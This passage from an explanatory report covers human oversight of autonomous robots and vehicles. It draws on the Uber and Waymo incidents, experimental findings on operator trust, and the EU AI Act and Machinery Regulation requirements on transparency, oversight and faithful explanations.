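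The extra trust may have been justified. The responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other robot, and made fewer unhelpful contributions. But its advantage depended on being able to hold a conversation, and even in sessions counted as successful, communication broke down in nearly a quarter of exchanges. Spoken explanations would face the same problem, which would probably be worse next to a loud machine.

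### When the supervisor is part of the failure

Accident investigators have documented over-trust in a person supervising a self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path.

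About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid braking for false alarms. It alerted the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone, only about 0.2 seconds before impact. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

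An alert when the classification first changed would have given the operator about five seconds' warning that the software had not identified what was in front of the car. But if the car had sounded an alert for every object it could not classify with confidence, operators would soon have learned to ignore the alerts.

A more recent case involved a remote supervisor, and the mistake went in the other direction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the bus was showing flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, the assistant answered "No", and the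 Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The preliminary facts don't show why the assistant was wrong, so this can't count as a documented case of over-trust. If anything, the car relied too heavily on the person. The question may have made a mistake easier, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also relied on the assistant to give the safe answer, even though a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" would only cause a short wait. A system could require the assistant to confirm separately that the lights were off and the arms folded before the car moved.

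Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the investigation's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is reviewing whether a software update fixed a defect that could make Waymo cars pass school buses after slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that.

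In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey began asking seven driverless-vehicle companies what their remote assistants do, what qualifications they have, and what standards apply to their work.

### What operators ask for and what experiments supply

The field studies and the laboratory experiments mostly concern different kinds of information.

| Information | Requests from the field | Examples from experiments |
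|---|---|---|
| Track record | Mine rescuers wanted to see trials and past missions | The face-matching participants knew how often the system was right |
| Limits | Rescuers wanted tests in dust and smoke | The skin-lesion participants learned that small image changes could alter the result |
| Current state | Rescuers wanted gas levels and the robot's location, and bicycle assemblers wanted the arm's status | The scout reported its sensor readings |
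| Reasons for one decision | Little demand in the published accounts | Most studies of explanations tested these |

Researchers often study in the laboratory how complete a robot's explanation should be. MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, describes an experiment in which 36 people watched a robot sort things by rules. They understood its actions best when the explanations left something for them to work out. Such explanations could be useful in training, but an operator with a moving robot arm in front of them has no time to work out what is missing.

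The two kinds of information overlap more than the table suggests. The scout's sensor readings described its current state, and they helped people decide more than many of the reasons tested in other experiments did. The trials in dust that the rescuers asked for could also make a track record useful for a single decision, because an operator who can see dust knows which results apply.

### What the AI Act requires

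The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires much of this information, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the maker must design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be complete and correct, and must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could create risks, and any features that provide information relevant to explaining its output.

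Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The maker must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a stop.

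Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it aims only for awareness. A maker could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but a warning didn't make people more cautious in the skin-lesion experiment. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum share of wrong decisions that overseers may accept, or explicitly require the maker to measure that share.

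### Which robots the rules cover

Before July 2026, these requirements were due to apply directly to many robots with AI safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took machinery out of their direct scope. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU law on machine safety.

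| System | Source of the information and oversight requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in machinery, such as a factory robot's learned safety system | Additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices, such as some surgical robots | The AI Act directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assigning work on the basis of workers' behaviour | The AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |
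| High-risk AI in cars and civil drones | The laws for those sectors, which must take the Act's requirements into account | Depends on later rules |

Systems used only for military purposes fall outside the Act, so it wouldn't protect the searcher if the scout belonged to an army.

AI in machinery such as a robot is high-risk only if it is a safety component, or itself a product under the Machinery Regulation, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union has clarified that AI intended solely for convenience, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. The arm that rejects castings would therefore probably not face the high-risk requirements, even if the castings later went into brakes. A component can still qualify if its failure endangers people, so a screen that shows a worker when it is safe to approach might be covered.

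Under the change, the Commission must carry over the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, but it isn't required to carry over Article 26. A factory's duty to assign trained people with the authority to overrule the robot would then have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission puts into the additions.

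Makers also lack detailed standards to work from. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### Robots that must say why

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Where relevant, it requires a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This doesn't depend on the additions due in 2028. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a robot whose neural network stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

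The regulation also covers autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if this supervisory function isn't active.

The current standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, date from 2025. The first covers the robot and the second its installation and use. Their requirements include protections such as protective stops, safe distances and limits on how hard a robot may press against a person. These protections work whether or not the operator trusts the robot, which is important when there is no time to read anything, but they don't help the operator make judgments such as whether a casting is cracked.

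### Whether the stated reason must be true

None of these rules explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot's stated reasons to be comprehensible, but a plausible invented reason can be comprehensible too. Its accuracy requirement for remote supervisors covers what the machine is doing and where it is. In the AI Act, "correct" applies to the instructions supplied with a system, not to the text the system later generates.

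A regulator could still object to false reasons. If the scout reports that its camera has found nobody when the camera has failed, the searcher can't interpret the word "safe" correctly, which is what Article 14 is supposed to make possible. This objection is strongest when the false statement is about a sensor, because anyone can compare it with the sensor's log. The objection is harder to make when a neural network gives a false reason for a movement, because someone would first have to show what caused the movement. The rules prescribe no test for this, although researchers have tried several, such as editing a robot's reasoning trace or removing the object it mentions.

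The Machinery Regulation provides for some of the evidence needed to check an explanation. For software that ensures a safety function in self-evolving machines, the control system must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. An investigator could use these records to rerun a decision with one fact changed, as Love and colleagues did with behaviour trees, and compare the result with the reason the operator received. This would work only if someone had also saved the explanation, which the regulation doesn't expressly require.
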